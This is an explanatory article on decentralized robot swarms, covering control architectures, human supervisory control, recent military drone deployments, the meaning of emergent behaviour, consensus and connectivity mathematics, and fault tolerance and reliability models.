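# Emergent behaviour in decentralized robot teams and how human operators understand and correct it

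## Decentralized robot teams and the people who supervise them

In a decentralized robot team, each robot chooses its next action based on its own sensor readings and messages from nearby robots, and no single controller directs them all. Engineers have proposed such teams for search and rescue, environmental monitoring, surveillance and space exploration, and armed forces have begun to use small ones in combat. A large team whose robots follow simple rules about their neighbours is usually called a swarm. Its robots often have no individual addresses, so a person cannot send an order to a particular robot. The operator is the person who supervises the team and may send it commands.

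Suppose forty small drones have to cross a valley together without a planned group route. Each drone senses the drones around it and follows three rules: move away from neighbours that are too close, match the heading of those at a middling distance, and move toward those farther away. The rules come from a model of how animals move in groups, which Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) describe in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* by the radii of three zones around each individual, for repulsion, orientation and attraction. Drones that follow these rules can travel as a flock, but each controls only its own heading. The flock's heading results from all forty drones adjusting at once, so an operator who wants the flock to turn left has no single drone to instruct.

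Suppose six uncrewed aircraft with different cameras and fuel loads have ten sites to photograph. When a new site comes up, each aircraft calculates how much fuel the trip would use, or how much it would delay the jobs it already has, and sends that figure to the others as a bid. The lowest bidder takes the site. If it runs low on fuel and has to turn back, the site goes up for auction again. This team is easier to talk about than the flock, because every aircraft has a name and a list of jobs, and the operator can look up where aircraft 4 is going. It is harder to say why aircraft 4 has that job, because that depends on five other bids.

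Kolling and colleagues distinguish swarms from other multi-robot systems roughly as follows. Robots in other multi-robot systems have explicit goals, make individual and group plans, and can take different roles. In a swarm, the group's behaviour emerges from local interactions without anyone stating it explicitly, and a single robot probably could not do anything useful alone.

### How much to centralize

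The flock and the auction are examples of two of the four designs described in *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015), a military analyst's article on command and control. The article orders the designs by how widely they spread decisions. Under centralized control, every vehicle sends its data to one planner, which gives each vehicle its own task. Under hierarchical control, squad-level controllers each direct a few vehicles and answer to higher controllers. In coordination by consensus, the vehicles exchange messages until they converge on a decision by voting or by auction, as the six aircraft do. In emergent coordination, each vehicle reacts to what the others do without negotiating, like a bird in a flock.

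These designs need different amounts of communication. A planner or a hierarchy can reach a good-enough plan quickly, but only if the links have enough bandwidth to carry the data to a central point and the orders back out. Consensus works with less bandwidth. Emergent coordination can work with no direct communication, with vehicles watching one another or leaving marks in the environment for others to find. Termites coordinate their building through such marks, which zoologists call stigmergy. However, a fully decentralized team can be slow because it may need many rounds of adjustment to reach the best solution.

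Russian V2U attack drones coordinate by sight, so an enemy has no radio link between them to jam. According to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article that The Straits Times reprinted in March 2026, the drones in a group have wings of different colours. A red drone might take the highest-priority target and an orange one the next, and a drone that sees its predecessor miss takes over the missed target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and cause its followers to do the same, sending several drones to the wrong targets even though each has followed its rule.

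Designers accept such risks for several reasons. The most pressing in war is jamming, because vehicles that depend on a distant planner can't work as a team when they lose radio contact with it. Vehicles also get shot down, and Scharre points out that when a swarm has no central controller, an enemy can cripple or hijack some of its members but not the whole swarm. Decentralized teams are also easier to scale, because a robot that attends only to its neighbours has about as much to do in a group of four hundred as in a group of forty, whereas a central planner's work grows with every vehicle. Kolling and colleagues count robustness to individual failures and scalability as the key advantages of swarms, and attribute both to the robots' simple, distributed coordination.

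Scharre cautions that a fully decentralized swarm could be harder for an operator to control, because people may not be able to predict its specific actions in advance. He expects practical systems to combine centralized and decentralized control. For instance, neighbouring vehicles might coordinate through emergent behaviour while a central program moves whole squads and a person decides on strategy. A team might also use a central planner when it has enough bandwidth and switch to local decisions when it doesn't. That would be sensible engineering, but the operator's understanding of how the team makes decisions could become outdated mid-mission.

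### Supervisory control

A pilot who flies one drone by remote control steers it throughout, while the operator of a robot team mostly watches and steps in occasionally. Human factors researchers call this second kind of work supervisory control. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, defines it as a process in which a person intermittently interacts with a computer, receiving feedback from it and giving commands to the task that the computer controls. The person's work shifts from steering to planning and judgement.

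How much control an operator has depends on what the system does when the operator does nothing. Cummings and colleagues illustrate this with the American Patriot missile system, which has two modes. In the semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. This is "management by consent", and the operator is commonly described as "in the loop". In the automatic mode, the system launches unless the operator vetoes it within about 15 seconds. This is "management by exception", with the operator "on the loop".

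Crews typically left the Patriot in automatic mode. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado in friendly airspace, and on 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a mission. Operators could formally veto the system's decisions, but they had too little time to understand what it was about to do. False targets were a known problem on Patriot screens when other batteries operated nearby, and Cummings and colleagues judge 15 seconds too short to sort them out or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. The operator of a decentralized team can face the same problem, because they have to work out the combined result of many machines' decisions.

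One person can be in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others. In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop drone software for the Ukrainian company Swarmer, describe a command centre where software works out which drone is best placed to continue a mission, based on its location, payload and chances of survival. The software assigns the drone without the operator's approval, but a person confirms the target and decides whether to strike.

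Kolling and colleagues give three reasons to keep a human operator when robots coordinate themselves. First, an operator can recognize and compensate for shortcomings in the robots' autonomy. The mathematical guarantees of many swarm algorithms hold only under simplifying assumptions, such as a field without obstacles, and a person looking at a map may notice that half the robots are stuck behind a wall. Second, an operator may have information that the robots lack, such as a phone report that friendly troops have moved into the search area. Third, people's goals change. A swarm searching for one lost hiker has no rule for detecting that the hiker has been found and has reported a missing companion.

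The first of these reasons has some experimental support, though only in complex environments. In *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis (2012) had operators direct simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots that collected information from points scattered over a map, and compared the results with those of an autonomous swarm. The autonomous swarm did better in open terrain, but operators who could select groups of robots and give them instructions did better in complex environments. Operators can therefore help where the terrain breaks the algorithms' assumptions, but their intervention can do harm elsewhere. Scharre similarly notes that people in charge of swarms will need training to know when to correct the system and when a correction would make the outcome worse.

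In 2004, M. L. Cummings of MIT published one of the earliest papers on the main challenges of supervising swarms, and called for research on how operators and autonomy interact. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan (2004) dealt with the wider case of military forces that share data over a network in *Human Supervisory Control Issues in Network Centric Warfare*. They listed eight issues, including information overload, how much to automate, and how operators divide their attention. In their later chapter on network-centric operations, they added accountability, as well as trust and reliability. The chapter opens its discussion of overload with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, when hundreds of alarms reached operators in a very short time. The operators coped by concentrating on several wrong hypotheses and ignoring information that did not fit.

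### Teams in use

In 2015, Kolling and colleagues wrote that most robot swarms were still confined to laboratories and simulations. Small teams have since been used in war. According to The Straits Times, the first swarm used in combat was one the Israeli army sent to find Hamas rocket crews in Gaza in 2021, though it is unclear how those drones communicated with one another.

The best-documented case, the use of Swarmer's software by Ukrainian units, became public in September 2025 with The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025). A Ukrainian officer said that his unit had used the system more than a hundred times over the past year. Most missions used three drones and some as many as eight, while tests had gone up to 25, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. In the basic arrangement, one operator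 directs a scout to find a target and two bombers that then engage it automatically. Swarmer says the drones decide the order of attack themselves and adapt when a battery runs low, Cherevko (2025) reports in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*.

A mission with one operator still has a crew of three, down from nine, according to Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025). The other two are a navigator and a mission planner. The larger totals also come from the company. Kupriienko cited more than 70,000 operations by September 2025, and Fink and Westlake cited more than 100,000 combat missions by September 2026. A mission that the software supported may have involved only one drone, so these totals are a poor measure of how often drones have cooperated. The officer's figures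 are smaller and come from one unit, but they are more useful.

Other Ukrainian systems follow a similar pattern. With Pasika, made by the Lviv company Sine Engineering, drones fly themselves to an area and orbit there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that a unit called Lasar's Group assigns a single pilot to a raid by five bombers because of a manpower shortage.

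Having one person in charge of several drones does not make them a decentralized team, however. *Multi-drone control* (2026), a 6 November notice from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map, the software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group, and the drones fly there without GPS. The operator switches between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. On Scharre's scale, this system is close to a central planner. The ministry credits it with doubling one battalion's cargo deliveries within a month, but this is an official figure for a unit the ministry chose to present, and other things may also have changed that month.

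The same uncertainty applies to a recent American test. Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, reports a live-fire demonstration with coordinated drone strikes. At the Grafenwöhr range on 12 November 2026, an uncrewed ground vehicle drove out of a shipping container and launched 18 drones at a target. The drones may have exchanged data and divided the work, or they may have carried out tasks that people had prepared. The two would look much the same from the ground, and GSMinfo's *Армія США показала робота, який виїжджає з контейнера й запускає рій* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, points out that the Army has not explained how the launch system worked, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

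The United States is also funding tools for operators. On 19 November 2026 the Department of War announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes as software for directing different kinds of uncrewed vehicle together. The department hopes to buy a system that lets one person command a large mixed fleet, but the project is still a competition, with up to $100 million in awards. Companies go through successively harder rounds of live testing, and the department plans to publish the results once the contest ends, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*.

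China has advertised much larger numbers. On 25 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a system called Atlas, in which one person in a command vehicle reportedly manages up to 96 drones. In the footage, the system identifies one of three similar-looking targets as a command vehicle and sends drones after it. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and state-affiliated experts, and that nobody has verified it independently. A staged demonstration against three prepared targets would also reveal little about how the system copes with jamming or losses. In the same month, some Ukrainian analysts thought that mature swarms of even tens of drones were still two or three years away, largely because the mesh networks drones use to share data are hard to extend to bigger groups.

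## How local rules produce group behaviour, and what "emergent" means

The forty drones that cross the valley end up flying on a common heading, although nobody programs that heading into them. This behaviour is emergent, which means it is a group-level pattern that arises from interactions between the robots and is not contained in any single robot's program. Other examples are the shape of a flock and the way six aircraft divide ten sites among themselves by bidding.

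Some writers define "emergent" more narrowly. *UAV Swarming?* (Clough, 2002), a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes emergent behaviour as the result of many individuals' interactions "that one might not predict", and contrasts it with deliberate behaviour, which exists because people want it. Yet one of the paper's examples is aircraft flying in a V, which air forces want and which a pilot can predict from four rules: follow the leader, fly off either wing, hold altitude, and don't hit anyone.

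Whether a behaviour is emergent depends on how it arises. It is unpredictable if someone who knew the rules and starting conditions could not work it out beforehand, and unintended if it is not what the designer and operator wanted. A lone robot that picks its search direction at random is unpredictable, but its behaviour is not emergent because it interacts with nothing. A flock is both emergent and intended, because designers choose flocking rules to produce it. If a drone flies to the wrong field because someone mistyped a coordinate, its behaviour is unintended but not emergent.

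How opaque a team's behaviour is depends on the person in charge and the display they are using. An engineer with the message logs could work out why aircraft 4 won a site, but an operator who sees only icons on a map could not. A schedule for fifty vehicles may be just as opaque even when a single central planner produced it. An operator who cannot understand a flock's behaviour needs a better display rather than new flocking rules. But if the flock is doing something its designer did not want, a better display only makes the problem easier to see.

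### Three zones and four patterns

The valley drones' three rules are based on a simulation of fish schools and bird flocks by Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002), in *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*. Each simulated animal moves through three-dimensional space at a constant speed, has a blind cone behind it, and chooses a new direction ten times per simulated second. If it has neighbours in its innermost zone, the zone of repulsion, it heads away from them and ignores all others. Otherwise it responds to neighbours in the zones of orientation and attraction, and gives the two directions equal weight when there are neighbours in both. The model then adds a small random error and limits how sharply the animal can turn in one step.

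Couzin and colleagues described the whole group with two numbers, polarization and angular momentum. They calculated polarization by treating each animal's heading as an arrow of length one, averaging the arrows and measuring the length of the result. It is 1 if all the animals head the same way and close to 0 if their headings cancel out. Angular momentum measures in a similar way how strongly the animals circle the group's centre.

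With 100 animals, the simulations produced four patterns, depending on the widths of the two outer zones. When the animals hardly align, they form a cohesive cloud with no consistent direction of travel, and polarization and angular momentum are both low. (Couzin and colleagues call this cloud a "swarm", a narrower use of the word than in robotics.) With a fairly narrow zone of orientation and a wide zone of attraction, the animals form a torus, circling an empty core with low polarization and high angular momentum. A wider zone of orientation produces a travelling flock whose members keep changing places. An even wider one produces a rigid, highly aligned group that moves in a nearly straight line.

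The animals can circle even though no rule in the model requires it. This circling formation, the torus, depends on details that a designer might think minor, such as the blind cone. When the animals could detect neighbours in every direction, the torus formed only in a very small range of zone widths. When the field of view shrank to about 230 degrees, groups commonly broke up whatever the zone widths. A drone's camera also has a limited field of view, so changing the camera could change the shape of the flock even if the flocking software stays the same.

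A small change in the width of a zone has little effect over most of its range, but near a boundary it abruptly turns a circling group into a travelling one. *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations* cites later experiments on living animals in which minor changes in individual behaviour, such as speed, caused similarly sudden changes in the state of the group. Clough expects real groups to change more smoothly, because their members' sensors differ and they do not all switch behaviour at the same moment. The simulated animals all had identical zones, so the sharpness may be partly a product of the model. However, Clough bases this point on biology and does not test it on robots.

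Differences between individuals also affect their positions in the group, and Couzin and colleagues did test this. When they gave the animals slightly different speeds, the faster ones gathered near the front. Animals that made larger random errors drifted towards the rear, and those with a smaller zone of repulsion moved towards the centre and the front. None of them had any information about its place in the group. In a flock of drones running the same kind of rules, an aircraft slowed by a worn motor would probably end up at the back, so an operator might see an ordering that nobody designed.

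### Collective memory

In those simulations the animals started from random positions and headings. Couzin and colleagues also tested what happens when the settings change after a group has formed a pattern. They kept the outer limit of the zone of attraction at 14 units and slowly increased the outer limit of the zone of orientation from 1 unit, giving the group 2,000 time steps (a little over three simulated minutes) at each value. Then they decreased it in the same way, and they repeated the procedure 15 times.

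As the limit increased, the cloud turned into a torus when the limit approached 1.5 units, and the torus turned into a travelling flock beyond about 2.5. As the limit decreased, the flock kept travelling until the limit fell below 1.5, then dissolved directly into a cloud. At a limit of 2 units, the group therefore circles if the limit was raised to that value and travels if it was lowered to it.

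Couzin and colleagues use the term collective memory for the way a group's behaviour depends on its history, although no animal in their model remembers anything. The past affects the group only through the animals' current positions and headings. Weak alignment is enough to keep a group flying in the same direction, but it cannot bring a circling group onto a common heading. Physicists call this kind of dependence on history hysteresis. Couzin (2009) later made the more general point that the same individual interactions can support several stable patterns of group behaviour.

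The settings alone therefore do not determine what the group will do, and an operator who reverses a command may not reverse its effect. Suppose a flock is circling over a site with the limit at 2. The operator raises the limit to 3 to move the flock along, then returns it to 2, expecting the flock to circle again. In this model the flock keeps going. This emergent response would baffle an operator who knows only the settings, but anyone who also knows the history could predict it. Kolling and colleagues also note that the pattern depends on initial conditions as well as parameters, and that this leaves open how an operator could move a group from one pattern to another.

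### Agreeing on a heading

Matching the heading of one's neighbours, the job of the middle zone, is simple enough to study by itself. It is an example of consensus, a process in which robots repeatedly adjust a value towards their neighbours' values until they agree. Kolling and colleagues trace one version to a physicists' model of self-propelled particles, which Jadbabaie and colleagues later analysed rigorously. In a basic form of the rule, all robots update together in rounds, and each replaces its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours' headings:

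hᵢ(t + 1) = (hᵢ(t) + Σⱼ hⱼ(t)) / (1 + dᵢ)

Here hᵢ(t) is the heading of robot i after t rounds, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and dᵢ is the number of neighbours it has.

Suppose five robots are in a line and each communicates only with the robots directly beside it. In each round, every robot turns to the average of its own heading and its neighbours' headings. Four robots start on the intended course, 0 degrees, and the robot at one end starts 26 degrees off. In the first round, that robot averages 26 and 0 and turns to 13 degrees, while its neighbour averages 26, 0 and 0 and turns to about 8.7. After the second round, the headings are roughly 10.8, 7.2, 2.9, 0 and 0 degrees. The error does not reach the robot at the far end until the fourth round.

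The headings must converge. An average lies between the smallest and largest of the values averaged, so the spread of headings cannot grow. After four rounds, each robot's heading includes some share of every robot's starting heading, so the spread shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every four rounds.

To find the heading the line settles on, we can give each robot a weight equal to the number of headings it averages. The two end robots average two headings each and the three inner robots average three, so the weights are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2, which add up to 13. Multiplying a robot's new heading by its weight gives the sum of the headings it averaged. When we add these sums along the line, each old heading appears once for the robot itself and once for each neighbour, which is as many times as that robot's weight. The weighted total is therefore the same after the round as before it.

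Because the total never changes, it fixes the outcome. When all five robots share a heading H, the total is 13H, and therefore

H = (2h₁ + 3h₂ + 3h₃ + 3h₄ + 2h₅) / 13

where the headings on the right are the starting ones. An end robot that starts 26 degrees off leaves the line 2 × 26 / 13 = 4 degrees off. An inner robot with the same error leaves it 3 × 26 / 13 = 6 degrees off. If every robot is in contact with every other, all the weights are equal and the group settles 26 / 5 = 5.2 degrees off after a single round.

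The same method works for other arrangements. Suppose one robot is a hub in contact with the other four, which are in contact only with it. The hub averages five headings and the others average two each, so the weights again add up to 13, but an error in the hub now has a weight of 5 out of 13.

| Who is in contact with whom | Robot that starts 26° off | Final shared heading | Rounds until all are within 1° of it |
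|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Either end | 4° | 12 |
| Line | Second or fourth | 6° | 12 |
| Line | Middle | 6° | 3 |
| Hub and four others | One of the four | 4° | 5 |
| Hub and four others | The hub | 10° | 3 |
| Everyone with everyone | Any | 5.2° | 1 |

The same error in one robot can thus put the team anywhere from 4 to 10 degrees off course, depending on which robots are near each other. Over ten kilometres, a team that is 4 degrees off misses by about 700 metres, and one that is 10 degrees off misses by about 1,700. This can happen without a defective robot, since the one that starts off course follows the averaging rule from then on. A robot with a jammed heading can't follow the rule, which is a worse problem.

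Designers have some control over who counts as a neighbour. Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues (2011), in *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, model a team with a matrix that records which members influence which. They found evidence that groups are more likely to hold together when each member responds to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours than when it responds to everyone within a set distance. However, using a fixed number also narrowed the range of group behaviour.

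### How fast the team agrees

Algebraic connectivity is a single number that measures how well a network holds together. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column for each robot. Each diagonal entry is that robot's number of neighbours, and each other entry is −1 if the two robots are in contact and 0 if they are not. The algebraic connectivity is zero exactly when the network consists of separate pieces, and adding links can raise it but never lower it. It is about 0.38 for the line of five, 1 for the hub arrangement and 5 when every robot is in contact with every other.

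The role of the algebraic connectivity, λ₂, is clearest in a slightly different consensus rule, in which each robot adds up the differences between its neighbours' headings and its own and turns by a small fixed fraction, ε, of the sum. The part of the disagreement that shrinks most slowly is then multiplied by 1 − ελ₂ in each round. With ε at 0.2, this part halves about every nine rounds in the line of five and about every three in the hub arrangement. In the averaging rule, a close relative of λ₂ that accounts for the weights sets the rate in the same way, and the disagreement along the line eventually shrinks by one sixth per round.

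The two rules also differ in the final heading they produce. Under the fixed-fraction rule, when two neighbours' headings differ, one robot adds the same amount that the other subtracts, so the total of the headings never changes. The line therefore settles 5.2 degrees off no matter which robot starts with the error. A designer who doesn't want a robot's position to affect its influence on the final heading can choose this rule, but position still affects how long agreement takes.

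Long, thin formations are slow to reach agreement. The algebraic connectivity of a line of n robots is 2(1 − cos(π/n)), which falls roughly as 1/n², so doubling the length makes agreement take about four times as long. Forty drones in single file would need about 560 rounds to halve their disagreement, again with ε at 0.2. If the valley narrows and forces the flock into single file, the drones become much slower to agree on a turn, even though their software and radios still work normally. An operator watching from above could easily mistake the delay for a lost command.

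These results assume that the neighbours stay the same, that every message arrives and that sensors are exact. Moving robots gain and lose neighbours depending on their headings. Agreement can still be proved if the links that appear during each successive stretch of time, taken together, connect the whole group. But the weights no longer stay fixed, so the simple formula for the final heading fails. Agreement on a heading also does not keep a group together. Couzin and colleagues point out that in the simplest alignment models, which have no attraction, individuals cannot form a group with its own boundary if there is any error in their movement.

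### Derivable only by simulation

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives the most useful philosophical definition of emergence for robot teams. A property of a whole system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating what every part does, moment by moment. The parts and their interactions fully produce the property, but there is no shortcut for deriving it without going through the steps.

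*Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (Bedau) places weak emergence between a broader notion and a more demanding one. The broader notion, nominal emergence, covers every property that a whole can have and its parts cannot. A circle has this kind of property because it is round and its individual points are not, even though its roundness follows immediately from the points all lying at the same distance from a centre. The more demanding notion, strong emergence, gives the whole causal powers that its parts cannot account for. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in science, and explaining a flock of drones does not require it.

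Bedau's standard illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris in every direction, and nobody knows how to tell from the rule alone whether it grows forever. Simulating it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps. If the rule is instead that any cell touching a live one comes alive and stays alive, a single live cell grows into a steadily expanding square, which we can predict without a simulation.

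By this test, the final heading of the five robots is not weakly emergent, because the weighted average gives it without simulating any rounds. The heading is still emergent in the sense that matters for robot teams, because it comes from the robots' interactions and the number 4 appears in none of their five programs. It is also entirely predictable. The patterns in Couzin's model are better candidates for weak emergence. Couzin and colleagues mapped them by running 30 simulations for every combination of zone widths, and offered no formula for predicting them.

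Some critics object that people call behaviour "emergent" only because they cannot yet explain it, and that a better theory will make the label unnecessary. Bedau replies that weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If a new Newton discovers a shortcut for deriving a property, that property was never weakly emergent, even if people believed it was. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through every step to derive a weakly emergent property, so human slowness is not the issue. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, adds that the complexity lies in the causal network itself, independently of any observer. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson (2013) that a definition based on what cannot be derived can only describe the limits of knowledge.

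The five-robot example shows which parts of the objection are right and which are wrong. Someone who had only watched simulations of the line might have thought that simulation was the only way to find its final heading. Working out the weights corrects that belief, but the robots' interactions still produce the heading exactly as before. The objection therefore defeats any definition that makes unpredictability part of emergence, but not the definition by origin. It also has some force against weak emergence in practice. Bedau concedes that he has no proof that the R pentomino's fate can't be derived without simulation, and argues that such claims can rest on empirical evidence instead. Calling a flock's behaviour weakly emergent usually means assuming, without proof, that nobody will find a way to derive it without simulation.

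An operator may still be unable to predict a property that is predictable in principle. Predicting a real flock by simulation would require the exact starting position of every drone and every later gust of wind and dropped message, and the simulation would have to run faster than the flock. Broad regularities are easier to find. Bedau notes that someone who runs many random starting patterns in the Game of Life can measure how often they produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid, without being able to say whether a particular new pattern will. Similarly, an operator can use Couzin's map of zone widths to predict that a flock with certain settings, starting from scattered positions, will probably form a circle, but not which way it will turn, because the direction is random in the model.

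## When emergent behaviour is faulty

Suppose the operator wants the forty drones to fly through the valley to the far side, but they reach its mouth and begin to circle. A group pattern that arises from the robots' interactions is faulty emergent behaviour if it defeats the operator's intent, whether or not any single robot is defective. The operator sees only the circling, which could have at least four causes.

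A component fault in one drone, such as a stuck rudder that keeps it turning, can make its neighbours turn too, because they match its heading. The remedy is to land that drone or make the others stop responding to it.

The drones' rules can combine to produce faulty behaviour even when every drone works properly. Couzin's simulated animals circled for this reason at some zone widths. Replacing drones would not help, because the replacements would run the same software. Someone has to change the rules or their settings.

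Robots may also follow their specification exactly and still not do what its author intended. If the mission file requires the flock to hold at the valley mouth until all forty drones have arrived, and one never took off, the other thirty-nine will circle until their batteries run low. The flocking rules contain no error, but the instruction needs a time limit.

Correct behaviour can look faulty. A flock that appears to be circling on a flat map may be climbing in a spiral to clear a ridge. In that case, the operator should leave the flock alone, and the display should show altitude.

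A remedy for one of these causes can make another worse. Widening the zone of orientation might get a flock with badly combined rules moving again. But if the cause is a stuck rudder, a wider zone makes more neighbours copy the defective drone. An operator who orders a climbing flock to fly straight ahead may send it into the ridge.

If a pattern would disappear with every robot working properly, the cause is a component fault. If it would persist but doesn't match what someone asked for, the fault is probably in the rules. If it would persist and does match, the specification is at fault only if an operator who knew all the facts would still object.

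Safety engineers similarly distinguish random errors, which come from hardware, from systematic errors, which come from design. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) applies this distinction to swarms and points out that engineers must look for design errors in both the single robot and the swarm as a whole. Design errors in the swarm are much harder to find when the intended behaviour is emergent. In one example, a swarm gathers scattered pucks into a heap. The robots cannot sense that the job is done, so if nobody stops them they may break up the heap and build another elsewhere. The robots work properly and their rules do gather pucks, but nobody specified when to stop.

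### One jammed robot

In the line of five robots that average their headings, an end robot that starts 26 degrees off course pulls the group only 4 degrees off, because it follows the averaging rule from then on. If its steering is jammed at 26 degrees, however, it keeps transmitting that heading, and its neighbour keeps including it in the average.

Eventually all five robots head 26 degrees off course. The jammed robot never leaves that heading, so the gap between its heading and 26 degrees is always zero. Averaging evens out the robots' gaps, as it did in the sound line, so the other robots' gaps can only shrink towards zero. The robot at the far end is halfway to the wrong heading after 20 rounds and within 1 degree of it after 73. The same reasoning applies to any team in which a chain of contacts links every robot to the jammed one.

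Adding healthy robots does not change the result. Suppose N robots are all in contact with one another and one of them jams. Each healthy robot averages N headings, one of which is always 26, so its gap from 26 shrinks to (N − 1)/N of its previous size each round.

| Robots, all in contact | Final error if one starts 26° off but then follows the rule | Final error if one jams 26° off | Rounds until the jammed robot has pulled the rest halfway |
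|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2° | 26° | 4 |
| 40 | 0.65° | 26° | 28 |
| 400 | 0.065° | 26° | 277 |

A larger team dilutes a bad starting value, which enters the calculation only once, but it only briefly delays the effect of a jammed robot, whose heading enters again in every round. The healthy robots have no other information about the intended course to counteract the jammed heading. At ten rounds per second, the rate in Couzin's simulations, even the team of 400 is halfway to the wrong heading in under half a minute. If two robots jam on different headings, the team never agrees on a heading. With the ends of the line of five stuck at 26 and 0 degrees, the three robots between them settle at 19.5, 13 and 6.5 degrees, and the line pulls apart.

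Designers can limit the damage by giving every robot its own record of the ordered course. If each healthy robot includes the ordered heading, 0 degrees, as one extra value in its average, the fully connected team settles where

(N + 1)h = (N − 1)h + 26 + 0

which gives h = 13, whatever the size of the team. Counting the ordered heading nine times brings the error down to 2.6 degrees, but the robots then pay less attention to one another.

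Another option is for each robot to discard the highest and lowest headings it receives before averaging the rest with its own. In the fully connected team, one jammed robot then cannot pull the others outside the range of the healthy robots' headings. Redundancy does help here, because a robot needs more than two neighbours to have any of their headings left to average. In the line of five, no robot has more than two, so each would discard every heading it received.

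### Robots that fail only partly

Unlike a robot that loses all power, the jammed robot keeps influencing its neighbours. Winfield and Nembrini found the same contrast when they analysed the possible faults of a swarm that surrounds a target, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. Their robots stay together by radio. Each regularly transmits its own identity and those of its neighbours, and turns back when it loses contact with a neighbour that few of its other neighbours can still reach.

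One analysis of a robot swarm covered six faults: failure of the motors, the radio, the obstacle sensors, the target sensor, the control software, and everything at once. It examined how each would affect five group behaviours if it struck a few robots. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. All six serious combinations involved a robot that stays in place while its radio keeps working. The others still count it as a member and turn back to keep in touch with it, so it anchors the swarm. A robot with a dead radio wanders off, and a robot with no power becomes an obstacle to drive around, so total failure was the least harmful fault for the swarm.

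Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested a swarm of ten e-pucks, which are small tabletop robots. The swarm had to travel to an infrared beacon, but no single robot could sense the beacon's direction, only whether the beacon was shining on it or another robot was in the way. Robots in the light kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in shadow, and this difference made the group drift towards the beacon. The drift needed at least five robots, so it was a property of the group.

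The experimenters then disabled one or two robots and measured how long the rest took to get clear of them, with ten runs per condition.

| Disabled robots | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One, completely | 387 seconds |
| Two, completely | 453 seconds |
| One, motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two, motors only | 1,279 seconds, and only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

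A robot that failed completely delayed the swarm by about a minute. A robot with failed motors delayed it by about nine minutes, because it kept flashing the infrared signal that its neighbours used to find the centre of the group. In one run, a healthy robot stayed behind and circled the failed one. When two robots had failed motors, as many as three healthy robots did the same. Times varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for one motor failure was 417 seconds), so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

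With one failed robot, the swarm always freed itself eventually, so an operator who saw it stall might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was permanently stuck. With two motor failures, that conclusion would have been right in four runs out of ten.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Winfield and Nembrini's first reliability model was crude. They assumed that a robot either works, has failed motors (with probability p₁) or is completely dead (with probability p₆), and modelled the reliability of a swarm of N robots as

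R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

The first term is the chance that no robot has failed motors, and the second removes the case in which every robot is dead. With p₁ at 0.001 and p₆ at 0.1, reliability peaks at about 99.6 per cent with three or four robots, then falls to 96 per cent with 40 and 90 per cent with 100, because each extra robot is another potential anchor. Winfield and Nembrini themselves urged caution about this result. The formula treats a single anchor as fatal, which the later experiment contradicts, and counts a swarm as working even with only one robot left.

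Bjerknes and Winfield replaced it with a standard engineering model, in which a system of N parts works as long as at least k of them do:

P = Σ C(N, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to N

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N, and r is the chance that a given robot is still working after time t. This chance is r = e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time before a robot fails. The value of M used here, eight hours, comes from another team's two-year record of 13 robots.

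They chose k and t from the experiment. They set k at 90 per cent of N because the swarm could reliably escape when one of its ten robots had a motor failure, but not when two did. They set t to the time the swarm needs to get clear of a failed robot, which grows in proportion to N. A swarm with four times as many robots is twice as wide and, with this algorithm, moves at half the speed, so it takes four times as long to get clear. Ten robots needed 879 seconds, so t is 87.9 seconds per robot.

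The calculated reliability is about 0.9 for a swarm of 20 robots but only 0.5 for 40, because more robots fail while a large swarm is still escaping the earlier failures. A swarm of 35 takes about 51 minutes to escape. If its robots last eight hours on average, about a tenth of them break down in that time, which is the most the model allows. If they last 24 hours on average, the swarm size at which reliability is 0.9 rises from 20 to 70.

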